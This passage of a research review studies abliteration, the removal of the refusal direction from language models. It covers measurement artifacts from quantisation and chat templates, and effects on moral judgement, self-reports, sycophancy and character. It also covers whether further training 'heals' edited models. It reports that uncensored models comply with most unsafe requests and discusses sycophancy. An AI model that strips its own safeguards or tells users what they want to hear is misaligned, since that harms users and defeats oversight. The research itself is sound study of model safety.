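Fafuła twice found differences that came from the surrounding software. An earlier pilot used quantised models, which store weights less precisely to save memory, and different tools had quantised the source and edited versions. The pilot suggested that abliteration removed doubt, including low-confidence predictions, but with unquantised weights the edited Gemma made more of them than its source. The pilot model also changed its prediction across five repeated runs in 45% of cases, compared with 5 to 9% in the final study.

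The second problem was in the chat template, a file that turns a conversation into the text a model receives. HuiHui AI's Gemma came with an outdated template that put stray brackets and line-break codes into the instructions, so the two versions received different prompts. Fafuła found this by comparing the number of tokens each version received, then discarded the edited Gemma's results and reran all 5,400 predictions with the correct template.

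The paper concludes that such artifacts are "the rule, not the exception" in studies of community models. Two cases in one project are not enough to establish that, but the same mistake has many chances to occur. 10a Labs found that other accounts often repackage uncensored models. Each repackaging can change the precision or the template, and either change could also affect a benchmark score. A comparison of source, edited and healed models therefore needs the same precision and identical prompts for all three. Otherwise, a template corrected during healing could be mistaken for a repaired ability.

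The online post *What happens when we remove safety-conscious refusal tendencies from a model* shows how hard it can be to interpret a difference without such checks. In its experiment, Gemma-4-31B and an abliterated version each held conversations with a copy of itself. After a harmless opening prompt, a classifier that used only word choice identified the version about 80% of the time. One that used message lengths and how often conversations got stuck was right 55% of the time. The models were quantised, and the post warns that the difference may come from incidental changes to the model rather than from the loss of refusal.

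### Moral judgement and self-reports

Some changes in behaviour are easier to trace to the deleted direction, because researchers deleted it themselves and compared the result with deleting random directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how accurately models judged whether actions were right or wrong. After the deletion, accuracy barely changed in OLMo-3-7B, from 0.75 to 0.73, but fell from 0.75 to 0.60 in Llama-3.1-8B. The changes in OLMo and a Qwen model were no larger than those from deleting random directions.

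Reblitz-Richardson offers a possible reason for the difference, based on swapping parts of the activations between matched requests to see which parts affected refusal. In OLMo, refusal responded mainly to a signal for harm, while in Llama it drew on moral content more broadly. Removing the refusal direction might therefore disturb moral judgement more in Llama. The causal evidence is thin because the detailed test covered only OLMo and 42 pairs of requests.

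*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* measured self-reports and MMLU scores in six models before and after removing the refusal direction. The researchers asked each model whether it had intended to give an answer, and in some cases they had written the opening of that answer themselves. Before the edit, Qwen3-14B claimed its own answers as intended 74 points more often than answers with a planted opening. After the edit, this gap almost disappeared in all six models, while MMLU scores changed little. Removing random directions also closed part of the gap in some models. In Qwen3-14B, it closed the gap about as much as removing the refusal direction did, but in Gemma-3-27B it left the gap nearly unchanged.

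The edit can make other self-reports more accurate, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found for reports of concepts that researchers had inserted into a model's activations. The edited Gemma-3-27B detected 63.8% of the insertions, up from 10.8%, but it also reported an insertion in 7.3% of the trials that had none, up from zero.

The same study suggests that the choice of healing method could matter for such behaviour. The researchers trained copies of a version of OLMo-3.1-32B that had been through SFT but not preference training, and scored each copy by its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false alarms. The copy trained with DPO scored +14.4 points. The copy trained with SFT on only the preferred answers scored −13.5, meaning it reported insertions more often when there were none than when there were some. The starting model had not lost its refusal direction, so this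 was not a test of healing, but it shows that SFT and DPO can have opposite effects on a behaviour that MMLU and GSM8K do not measure.

### Character in models that comply with everything

Sosis, Roger and Khursheed (2026) studied models trained or edited to comply with every request. They examined remaining refusals, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), how easily prompts steer the models, and whether the models' character is coherent. They found that training on synthetic documents and character-related questions reduced such problems.

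Findings about fine-tuned models don't automatically apply to abliterated ones. Fine-tuning a model to comply trains it on many examples of a compliant assistant, and it may pick up other traits from them. Abliteration gives the model no answers to imitate, so any change in character is a side effect of deleting the direction. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compares the original, abliterated, supervised fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on tests of personality, truthfulness and ethics, which makes it suitable for separating these effects.

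Uncensored models of all kinds often still refuse some requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average. That average combines different methods of removing refusal, so it can't be used to tell which method leaves more refusals.

Sycophancy can increase through fine-tuning alone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 points on the original questions and by 11 points when the user also stated a belief. A healing dataset full of friendly answers might have a similar effect. The effect of removing refusal on sycophancy is harder to predict. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) adjusted sycophancy in models' activations and found that refusal of harmful requests did not consistently change with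 it. Abliteration alters refusal rather than sycophancy, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to test the two separately.

### Could character training help after a weight edit?

Training on documents and questions about character is meant to teach a model what kind of assistant it is. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a version based on a constitution, a written set of rules. The model first trains on synthetic documents that describe the rules in various settings. It then trains on questions to which a rule applies, with answers written by another model that was given the constitution. These training examples contain only the questions and answers, so the model has to learn the rules instead of reading them from the prompt.

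In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on three intact models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used DPO to teach each model a persona, then SFT on the model's own reflections and conversations about its character. They then told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had another model identify its choice. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training for a "loving" persona.

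If three different models can converge this much, the same training might also remove many of the differences between a source model and its edited version. But the two would converge on the written persona, which may not match the source model's original character, so the edited model could become more coherent and still not resemble its source. A persona description is also unlikely to mention how often the model should predict rising share prices, so a change in that frequency might survive.

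Character training can change benchmark scores too. Maiya and colleagues report almost no loss of capability except in a deliberately misaligned persona, but in their results Qwen 2.5 7B's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with one benign persona and 47.4% with another, drops of about four standard errors each. Its WinoGrande score rose by more than 10 points. Abliteration often lowers TruthfulQA scores, and character training could lower them further.

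Distillation from the source model targets the original behaviour more directly. If the training prompts included decisions under uncertainty, distillation would push the edited model back toward the source's predictions. The two models might respond similarly to ordinary chat prompts, which would leave little for training to correct. No published results show how character training or distillation affects optimism or confidence in a healed model.

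### Measuring behaviour after healing

Glass and colleagues come closest to testing whether removing refusal makes answers longer and whether further training reverses that. They measured the same models before the edit, after it and after further training, but they tested each edit only on the behaviour it was meant to change. They therefore measured answer length for the brevity edit but not for the removal of refusal.

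Their results show that comparing a healed model with an unedited model given the same training matters for behaviour as well as for benchmark scores. Reinforcement learning shortened the brief answers of unedited models from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens on average, and those of Llama-3.1-8B from 169.8 to 131.3, so shorter answers from a healed model would not be evidence of repair.

Fafuła's task could measure such changes well. The interval for Gemma's optimism implies a standard error of about 1.9 points. If healing removed half of the 12.2-point shift, the 6.1-point change would be about three standard errors in a similarly precise comparison. This would take two more sets of 5,400 predictions, one from a healed model and one from a source model with the same extra training. Fafuła published all the models' decisions but not the analyst briefs and debates behind them, so other researchers would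 have to build a similar task themselves.
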